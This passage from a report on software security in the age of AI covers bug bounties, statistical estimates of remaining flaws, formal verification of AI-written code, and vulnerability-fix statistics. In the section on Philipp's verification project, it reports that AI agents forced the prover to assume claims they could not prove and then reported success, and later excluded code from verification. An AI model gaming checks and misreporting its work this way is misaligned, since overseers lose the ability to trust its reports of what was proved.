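The maintainers of curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. Since 26 October, they have asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepts that this gives attackers more time to use those flaws before users have a fix.

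### Ways to keep out bad reports

A bounty can require proof, such as a small program that triggers the flaw. Writing one once took a skilled hunter a lot of work, but according to Stenberg it now takes an AI tool "just a prompt or two". Requiring proof therefore adds little work for an honest hunter, and a reviewer can quickly reject a report whose proof does not run.

Proving that a bug exists doesn't show that it matters. The 45 findings that curl received in November came with programs to reproduce them. Of these, 41 described real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities. Many AI-written reports rely on combinations of settings that no real application would use.

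Bounty programs could also charge hunters a deposit and return it if the report is valid. Suppose the reward is $1,000. Without a deposit, a report with a 5% chance of being valid earns its sender $50 on average, which is enough to justify spending a few minutes producing it with a chatbot. With a $100 deposit, the sender loses $45 on average (5% of $1,000 minus 95% of $100). A report with a 50% chance still earns $450 on average, so careful hunters would keep sending them.

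People have repeatedly urged curl to charge a fee for each report, but Stenberg has resisted. International payments and refunds would create more work, and some people with real findings would not pay. A refundable deposit would have the same drawbacks and might also cause more arguments, because a hunter who disagreed with a rejection would have lost money as well as time. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) found that disputes and unresponsive companies were already among hunters' biggest problems.

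Bounty programmes can also favour hunters with a good record. HackerOne has a reputation system, but Stenberg found that it and the platform's other settings did not keep out enough bad reports. The survey by Akgul and colleagues may help explain this, since hunters ranked reputation among their least important motives. A company could still use past results to decide whose reports to read first, whether or not hunters care about their scores.

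The strictest version is to admit only invited hunters. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) describes the case for this. Even before AI-written reports, only 4% to 5% of submissions to the public bounties of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, and a small elite found most of the real flaws. But an invitation list would exclude people who might find one important flaw and never return. It would also have kept out the productive newcomers who joined Google's bounty in 2024, unless someone had already spotted their talent. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new hunters instead of trying to keep the old ones, because a new person is more likely to notice something different.

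### Flaws that a bounty will not reach

A public bug bounty can't cover AI outputs that a company keeps private, such as a program for internal use, a confidential contract, or a change to the code that trains its next model. The company could invite a few outsiders to examine them under a confidentiality agreement, but it would lose most of the searchers who make a bounty useful.

Even public software may attract little interest from bounty hunters. A company that released 1,000 AI-written programs a day could offer rewards for flaws in any of them, but hunters would choose which ones to examine. A program with few users might get no attention until an attacker had a reason to target one of those users.

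Most bounties also start late, because hunters usually work on software people have already installed. In Chromium, 79% of outside reports were about released versions, compared with about half of internal ones. Atefi and colleagues suggest encouraging hunters to examine development versions, so developers can fix more flaws before users are exposed.

Finally, a flaw may be worth more to an attacker than the company will pay. Exploit brokers buy flaws and resell them, sometimes to people who want to use them. If a broker offers $500,000 for a flaw that would earn $100,000 from a bounty, a hunter gives up $400,000 by reporting it. Many hunters would report it anyway, because they are honest or fear prosecution, but the bounty won't attract the others. The gap can be especially wide for programs that control money directly, such as smart contracts. *Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021)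 proposes a large fund to buy vulnerabilities at competitive prices, and argues that it would cost little compared with the losses from cybercrime. But an attacker who had already found a flaw would have no financial reason to sell it to the fund if they expected to make more by using it.

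## What can a clean test or a proof tell us about remaining flaws?

If a search for flaws in a program finds none, the result puts an upper limit on how easily someone searching in the same way could break it. That limit is often weaker than it looks, and it may not hold for an attacker with better tools. A machine-checked proof can rule out a type of flaw for every possible input, but only if the property proved is the right one and everything the proof relies on works as assumed. Both leave some residual risk, which is the chance that harmful flaws remain after testing has stopped finding them.

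### The rule of three

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts to break a program, and all fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as implausible if it makes the observed result less than 5% likely, so setting (1 − p)^n to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

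After 1,000 test attacks with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes, and the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a trillion. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 attempts are not enough to rule out a rate close to 0.3%. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success to about 1%, the developer needs a rate below one in a million, which takes three million test attacks with no successes to establish.

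The attempts also have to be independent. AI agents with the same instructions often try the same things. If every group of ten runs repeats one attack, 1,000 runs count as only 100, and the bound rises to 3%.

Finally, the rule assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the tester's. The ZIP unpacker from the first section would unpack three million archives of holiday photographs without trouble, but this would not show how it handles a malicious file name, because none of the archives has one.

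### Many flaws, each rarely met

A defender can search far more than an attacker and still miss the flaw the attacker finds. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, shows this with a simple model. Let M be the mean time to discovery, the average number of hours of testing needed to find one particular flaw. The chance of finding it in any given hour is 1/M, so the chance of still missing it after T hours is (1 − 1/M)^T. For large M this is very close to exp(−T/M). The chance that the defender has found the flaw is therefore

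1 − exp(−T/M).

Anderson imagines a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to show up. Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code and a large staff, and gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

If there are a million bugs, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds roughly 10,000 in a year, leaving 990,000, and the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%. The paper gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, but these don't follow from its own figures. Ten years of testing would raise Brian's chance only to 9.5%, and a 95% chance would take 300 years.

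Brian, the defender, does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, the attacker, but Paddy can use any bug, while Brian has to find the one Paddy found.

Anderson considers three possible ways around this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100,000 hours to find one that does, which is still only a hundredth of the time Brian spends in a year. Second, one change might remove many bugs at once. If half of them are the same kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) might stop all of those errors. Third, developers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they can find every bug in it.

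In the model, testing is random, but real testers have habits. Anderson points out in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that one person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second person may then quickly find several bugs. So a long run of clean results from one tester can mean that the tester has run out of ideas.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Developers don't know how many flaws a program started with, but two statistical methods use the pattern of flaws already found to estimate how many remain.

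Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For software, two reviewers examine the same code separately. Say the first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with eight on both lists. The first reviewer found eight of the second's 24 flaws, or one third. If the first reviewer also found a third of all the flaws, the total is about 90:

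30 × 24 / 8 = 90.

Together the reviewers found 46 different flaws (30 + 24 − 8), so about 44 of an estimated 90 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. If the reviewers had found six flaws in common, the estimated total would be 120, and with ten it would be 72.

Correlated errors can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a program has 40 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each of two reviewers finds a random half of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones. Each reports 20 flaws, and about ten appear on both lists. The method estimates a total of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 flaws, when there are 240. If the reviewers fix all 40 easy flaws, they may think they have finished, even though 200 remain for a more capable attacker to look for. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers have different specialities, because they then find few of the same flaws.

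The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, measures only how likely the next test is to find a new flaw. It divides the number of flaws found exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose a fuzzer runs a program on a million random files and triggers 40 different flaws, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next file triggers a new flaw is about 12 in a million, so the developer can expect to test roughly 83,000 more files to find one.

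This works because only 12 of the million tests triggered a flaw that no other test did. Each of those 12 would have revealed a new flaw if it had been run last, and none of the others would have. If the next test is like the earlier ones, its chance of revealing a new flaw should be about 12 in a million.

Correlated errors can also make this estimate too low. Suppose a developer runs every AI agent twice, and both copies always find the same flaws. Every flaw they find turns up at least twice, so the estimate is zero, even if the agents have looked at very little of the program.

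The estimate also doesn't apply to a more capable attacker, because it covers only further tests of the same kind. Years of fuzzing FFmpeg could have brought the estimate close to zero, but the slice-numbering flaw described earlier would have been no harder to find for Mythos Preview, which could read the source code.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

A developer can always keep searching, but each new flaw tends to take more processor time to find than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this with two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated larger searches by recording when each discovery happened and rescaling the times, so that an hour on one machine became half an hour on two, rather than running thousands of machines at once. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, so real searches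 would take more processor time.

Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same flaws again. On one set of 25 programs, a single machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a group of known vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. But each additional flaw found in the same time multiplied the number of machines required. If every extra flaw doubles that number, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines.

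The reason is that testers find the easy flaws first. If p_i is the chance that one test triggers flaw i, then the expected number of different flaws after n tests is

S(n) = the sum over all flaws of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n.

Each term is Anderson's formula for one flaw, except that some flaws can now be harder to find than others. Testers find flaws with a large p_i early, so the remaining flaws are ones they rarely trigger.

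Anderson's second paper has a similar result. After long testing, the failure rate falls roughly as K/t, where t is the time spent testing and K depends on how good the code was at the start. The number of flaws found between t and 2t hours is then K × ln 2, whatever t is. If testers find five flaws between hour 1,000 and hour 2,000, they will also find about five between hour one million and hour two million.

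Diminishing returns from fuzzing can help a defender who has already searched hard. In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google runs a fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month. Few attackers could afford that many machines, but attackers don't have to use the same fuzzer.

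AI models have clearly made some hard flaws easier to find. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important software. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Two earlier models each got past the second level only once. The newer Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

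That test changed the model but not the number of runs, so it shows that a better model can find more flaws in the same number of runs. It doesn't show whether the number of runs needed to find each new flaw still rises exponentially when someone keeps running one model. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the supply of hard flaws is far from exhausted, because each more capable model can find a new set of them. AISLE has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, but the argument fits the Firefox results, in which the second search found far more flaws than the first.

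Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain in the short term. Anderson's figures show one way that both could happen. Suppose Brian tests for a year and fixes every bug found, and then Paddy starts looking:

| Speed of both searches | Bugs left after Brian's year | Bugs Paddy then finds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 990,000 | about 1 |
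| 100 times faster | 368,000 | about 37 |
| 1,000 times faster | 45 | about 0.05 |

A moderate increase in speed helps Paddy, because Brian still leaves more than a third of the bugs unfixed and Paddy now searches 100 times faster. A very large increase helps Brian, who then fixes nearly all the bugs. But the calculation assumes that all the bugs are equally hard to find and that nobody writes new code. If harder bugs remain after Brian fixes the easy ones, or AI systems keep adding new programs, he may never come close to fixing them all.

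### Code that next year's models will attack

A developer can test only with the tools available today, while an attacker may examine the same code years later. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that AI-written code may therefore have poor "forward security", meaning that next year's models may break code that withstands today's.

Suppose today's best model needs 100,000 hours on average to find a flaw. A developer who runs it for 10,000 hours has a 9.5% chance of finding the flaw, so the test will probably come back clean. If next year's model needs only 1,000 hours on average, an attacker who runs it for 3,000 hours has a 95% chance. The developer can repeat the search with each new public model, but an attacker with a private model could still be ahead.

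Livshits also criticizes the broader practice of using AI checkers and AI attackers to secure AI-written code. A serious vulnerability often depends on an unusual chain of conditions, and large programs have too many such chains to try them all. When an automated attacker finds nothing, it has often just never tried the right chain.

Livshits would instead put hard constraints on the model while it writes, so that it cannot produce certain kinds of insecure code. For example, the model could be forced to write code that checks the bounds of every list before reading from it, or that cleans every piece of text before displaying it on a web page. For the ZIP unpacker, the constraint might require the program to check where each file name in an archive leads before using it. Such constraints resemble Anderson's new compiler, because one rule could remove a whole class of flaws without anyone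 finding each one.

Most current language models write a program from beginning to end, which makes it hard to enforce a rule such as "check every file name" along the way. A half-written program that hasn't checked a file name might still do so twenty lines later, so it's too early to tell whether it breaks the rule. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which draft the whole program and refine it repeatedly, so that a constraint can apply to the complete draft. Livshits also points out that many security fixes change only one or two lines, which suggests that constraints on small pieces of code could prevent many flaws.

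There is some evidence that steering a model while it writes code can make the code more secure. Livshits cites an earlier method that raised the share of a small model's programs that were secure from 59% to 92%. That method does not guarantee secure code, and later research found that it could make programs function less well. Livshits proposes stricter constraints but reports no experiment with them.

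The proposal also depends on someone knowing the rule in advance. A generator could keep every secret out of published reports only if someone had specified which settings were secret, and nobody had done that for Syft's password. A badly chosen rule can also leave a gap, as did the earlier check that tested only whether a path began with "/safedir".

### What a proof rules out

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker confirms every step. For the ZIP unpacker, the specification could require that the program never write a file outside the chosen folder, whatever archive it is given.

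If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, an attacker can't find an exception by searching longer or using a better model. This also deals with Livshits's worry about next year's models, at least for the property the proof covers.

In practice, verified code seems to contain few of the flaws that its proofs rule out. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, which is hard to program correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols (the rules by which the servers coordinate) and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many.

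A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that its author, Kim Morrison, built the library with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code over about two months and 660 sessions. The library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) returns exactly the original.

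A later test ran the library 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. But kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error that the test found in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The test also found a flaw in code the proofs did not cover, which could make part of the library stop working.

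The theorem covers only data that the library has compressed. An attacker can send a file that no working compressor would produce, and a user who wants protection against such files needs a different theorem.

### How flaws get past a proof

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere in the three systems. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that ran the verification.

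An attacker could have exploited one bug in the connecting code. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't stop users from putting those characters inside a command. A user could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the server would carry out both. The proof covered only what the servers did with a command after receiving it, so it could not rule out this bug.

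Other bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Chapar used a published method that assumes a reliable network, but sent messages in a way that let the network lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. A Verdi server crashed when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that crashed had been verified, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need.

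IronFleet's specification had a subtler gap. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet contained code to ignore the second copy. Without it, a customer's payment might go through twice. The researchers disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification had never required it to ignore duplicates. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider this behaviour part of the property they had set out to prove.

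An overseer could test a specification the same way, by removing a security check from the code and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require that check. This helps only with checks that somebody thought to write.

The study covered only three prototypes, so its numbers don't show how common such bugs are in verified software generally. But it does show that the boundary between verified and unverified parts is a good place to look for them. The researchers built a set of tests that concentrated on this boundary, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

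Verifying a design also doesn't verify the program that implements it. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* discusses Raft, a widely used method for keeping servers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers can still make mistakes when implementing it by hand, and the specification doesn't cover everything a working system needs.

Memory-safe programming languages have a similar limit. They normally prevent a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, but most let programmers turn this protection off for particular operations. In Rust, programmers have to mark these operations as "unsafe".

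In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in one of these operations in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several customers' virtual computers share one physical machine and keeps them apart. Such a monitor needs unsafe operations because it works directly with the hardware. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine write to the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily have used this to crash the physical machine, though the model did not manage to take control of it. A reviewer who relied on the language's general guarantee would have missed the flaw. A list of every unsafe operation would at least have shown the reviewer which code to check.

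### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, formal verification was impractical for most projects because experts had to write the proofs by hand, which could take years. In 2026, AI agents began doing much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a general programming tool, can write complete proofs in the proof language Coq without special training.

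*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the time people need to supervise AI agents and to do the same work by hand. AI agents wrote security software in the programming language SPARK, including encryption methods and programs for secure connections, and an automatic prover then checked it. The human supervisor spent about six hours on FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or roughly 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof. After allowing for other work such as reviewing the results, Philipp estimates that doing the job by hand takes 20 to 40 times as long as supervising the AI agents. The estimate rests on a single comparison, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

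Larger projects followed in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The work also found bugs that people had missed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so they had already gone through extensive random testing.

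*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved important security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

A proof checker checks all those lines, so nobody needs to read them. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what the proof establishes and how the processor behaves. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still enough material that a mistake could be overlooked. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues more generally that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust.

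The Anthropic and DeepMind projects both worked on compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. A compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is correct. Philipp's proofs cover only the source code, so they still depend on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program in compiled form, including the standard library code built into it.

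### What the proofs of AI-written code missed

The prover in Philipp's project confirmed 49,280 claims, but the guarantees for most of the software were limited. For every program that handled secure connections, the proofs showed only that certain errors, such as reading outside the bounds of a list, could not occur. They didn't show that the programs were secure, or even that they followed the relevant standards.

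Some mistakes therefore passed every proof. In a program for SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer securely, the agent put two ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. The initial exchange with another SSH program succeeded, and the error appeared only when the other program could not read the first encrypted message. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest version of the method. Standard test examples for the larger versions exposed the error.

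Both mistakes were fairly easy to find because they made the software fail in ordinary use. A latent defect could get through the same gap in the specification without causing a failure that testers would notice. For example, a program can compute the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which may allow an attacker to work out the key. Philipp's proofs did not cover timing, so the project used separate tools to test for timing differences.

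The agents also tried to get around the prover. When one could not prove some claims about its code, it added statements that made the prover assume they were true, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp changed the instructions to forbid this, but the agent later excluded parts of the code from verification. He could not ban exclusions completely because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, has to be outside the proof. An overseer therefore needs to check what an agent has left unproved, and why.

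Even the proof checker can be wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in Lean that made it accept a false proof of the theorem only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, though this doesn't mean that existing proofs are false. An agent under pressure to get a proof accepted might find and use such a bug. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

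Writing a whole project and proving it correct is harder than proving single functions correct. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave AI agents 43 projects based on real software. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the missing code in Lean and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed. An agent may fail to prove a specification because it ran out of time or because the code is wrong.

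Newer models or more time would probably raise these scores. In some cases the agents made their work easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. A company might accept slower code in return for a proof, though probably not everywhere.

The benchmark also showed how hard it is to write good specifications. The researchers had reviewed every one by hand, but the agents still exposed several mistakes in the specifications and sample code by proving them incorrect. This method can reveal that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that two of them conflict, but not that a specification leaves out something the user wanted.

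For everyday AI-written software, someone also has to confirm that the specification matches the request. Livshits describes Astrogator, a system that translates a user's request into a formal statement simple enough for the user to check. In tests on 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Livshits worries that the remaining cases go back to the developer, and that people who use AI to write software without reading the code tend to accept whatever the AI proposes.

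## After release, are flaws found and fixed in time?

Attackers are known to have used only about 1% of published software vulnerabilities. The speed of fixes has little to do with this. In large open-source projects, the flaws that developers caught had been in the code for four years on average, and many users never install the fixes. Attackers who want a flaw badly enough may start using it before a fix exists, as they did in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites.

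### What monitoring can see

The exposure window covers discovering a flaw, reporting it, fixing it and installing the fix, and an attack can come during any of these stages. Monitoring can reveal some attacks, but what it reveals depends on the stage.

Before anyone reports the flaw, the main clues are crashes and logs. A failed exploit may crash the program, so an unexplained crash is worth investigating. Logs record the requests a server received, but they can miss low-level attacks. The PHP flaws take effect while PHP is still reading a request, before the website's own code runs, so that code may never log the attack. Laracraft's *PHP2Shell*, a web agency's guide for server owners, warns that attempts leave few traces and that installing the fix does not show whether somebody got in earlier.

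Security companies also run honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers and have no real users. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes nine internet addresses that sent suspicious requests to its decoys around the time of the PHP fix. These decoys only imitate a vulnerable server, so they recorded the attempts but could not show whether any would have worked. A decoy that runs the real software can show this, but its owner then has to contain any intruder who gets in.

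Catalogues of flaws that attackers have already exploited help users decide which fixes to install first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the security company VulnCheck each keep one. After a fix comes out, anyone can scan the internet for servers that still report an old version number.

An unexploited flaw produces none of these signs, because the program still behaves normally. An overseer would therefore see a year without incidents whether the program had no vulnerabilities or ten that nobody had exploited.

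Old records can become useful once people know what to look for. After the PHP flaws became public, OffSeq searched its traffic for a form field that the attack uses and found no instances in the six weeks before 20 October but several in the two days after. Amazon found an earlier attempt in the records of its decoys. Developers of AI-written software therefore have good reason to keep logs for a long time, even if nothing in them looks suspicious today.

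### How long flaws stay in the code

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the time between the commit that introduced a vulnerability and the commit that fixed it. This lifetime includes the time taken to detect the flaw, report it and write a fix, but not to install the fix. It starts when a programmer adds the flaw, usually a little before release.

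Fixes are fairly easy to trace, because developers often put the CVE number in the commit message. It is harder to find when a flaw was introduced, because developers don't label it at the time. The researchers estimated this date from the fix. They looked up the last commit to change each line that the fix removed, and the lines next to any code it added. They then averaged the commit dates, giving more weight to commits that came up more often. If a fix affects four lines, three from a commit in 2012 and one from a commit in 2016, the estimate is 2013.

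An estimate of a single flaw's lifetime can be years off, but the errors mostly cancel out when averaged over many flaws. The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days, and the estimates were 117 days too long on average.

The full study covers 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 projects written mainly in C or C++:

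| Project | Purpose | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | Video processing | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU | Running virtual computers | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | Analysing network traffic | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
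| PostgreSQL | Database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump | Recording network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All vulnerabilities | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Flaw lifetimes closely track the age of a project's code, and a project that rarely rewrites its code has more chance to accumulate old flaws. The table is therefore not a ranking of the developers' skill.

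Up to about 5,000 days, the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1,501 days. The share of flaws that last longer than t days is then

exp(−t / 1,501).

By this formula, half the flaws last more than 1,041 days, and about 9% last more than ten years. Because the distribution is exponential, developers are as likely to fix a ten-year-old flaw in the coming year as a new one, with a chance of about 22% for each.

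The average lifetime of newly fixed flaws also rose by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were adding fewer and working through a backlog of old ones. Working through a backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which stayed exponential.

### Flaws missing from the average

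Like any record of detection lag, these lifetimes leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the measured average is lower than the true one by an unknown amount.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. One fuzzing tool has found more than 3,000 Linux bugs that developers then fixed, but most never received a CVE number, in some cases because the fix came before the next release. Counting any that were vulnerabilities would have lowered the average.

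Missing flaws distort the figures most for new code, which includes nearly all AI-written code. Suppose flaws in AI-written programs last 1,501 days on average and follow the same exponential distribution. A year after release, developers would have fixed about 22% of them, and those would have lasted 175 days on average. A company that averaged its own records would report a lifetime of under six months when the true average was over four years. It would do better to follow programs released in the same month and count how many flaws have been found after one year, two years and so on.

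AI searches may also raise the average lifetime of discovered flaws before they lower it. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this pattern from fuzzing, because testers would first clear out very old bugs and then catch new ones quickly. They found no sign of it in Linux, possibly because new fuzzing methods kept turning up more old bugs. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found would likewise add a very long lifetime to the average, even though finding it made the software safer.

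### How soon attackers strike

In the first half of 2026, the company VulnCheck catalogued nearly 500 vulnerabilities that attackers had used, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in the catalogue fell to 80 days, from 120 days in 2025.

But attackers did not get faster by every measure. The share of these flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The number exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, even though developers were publishing more vulnerabilities. The drop in the median therefore seems to come from flaws that attackers began exploiting a month or more after publication.

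Many projects publish a flaw on the same day they release the fix, so these figures show roughly how long users have to install it. They leave out the time a flaw existed before publication, which may be years. They also cover only the small share of flaws that attackers are known to use.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the 1,061 were also found recently, so attackers had less time to use them. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the figures, concludes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers.

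That conclusion may not hold for long. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that criminals and state-backed groups were using teams of AI agents to speed up their break-ins.

### From finding to fix in Project Glasswing

Finding flaws sooner helps only if someone fixes them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, provides the most detailed public record of how often flaws are fixed. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Most must have come from outside the open-source scans that Anthropic reports on publicly, because those scans had produced fewer than 40,000 suspected flaws.

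For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. Usually an outside security firm reproduces a suspected flaw and reassesses its severity. The reviewers check whether a fix already exists, then send a detailed report to the project's maintainers. Some maintainers have asked for reports without this check.

The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic and Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*.

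| | 22 May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Known fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

By 2 November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the suspected flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 (94%). If anything close to that share of the rest is real, tens of thousands of real flaws still need to be checked or reported.

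In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those fixes. And maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason explains less now. Even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports still had no known fix more than five months later. Some may have been duplicates or mistakes, which need no fix of their own. Anthropic also says serious bugs take two weeks to patch on average, but this leaves out bugs nobody has patched, just as the lifetime figures leave out flaws nobody has found.

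Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they control. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, people used Claude to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own companies' code. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that uses AI to write its own software should be able to fix flaws at a similar speed, at least until customers install copies.

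#### Disputed counts and severity ratings

In September, Garrity compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers had given to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is rated high or critical, maintainers can't use the rating to decide what to fix first. The ratings may differ partly because maintainers know better how people use their software, but maintainers may also have reasons to play down its flaws.

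Garrity also found that Anthropic's own records did not match: the dashboard gave 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. The gap has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in the November ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also uses the figure of 217, while the dashboard's count had reached 629.

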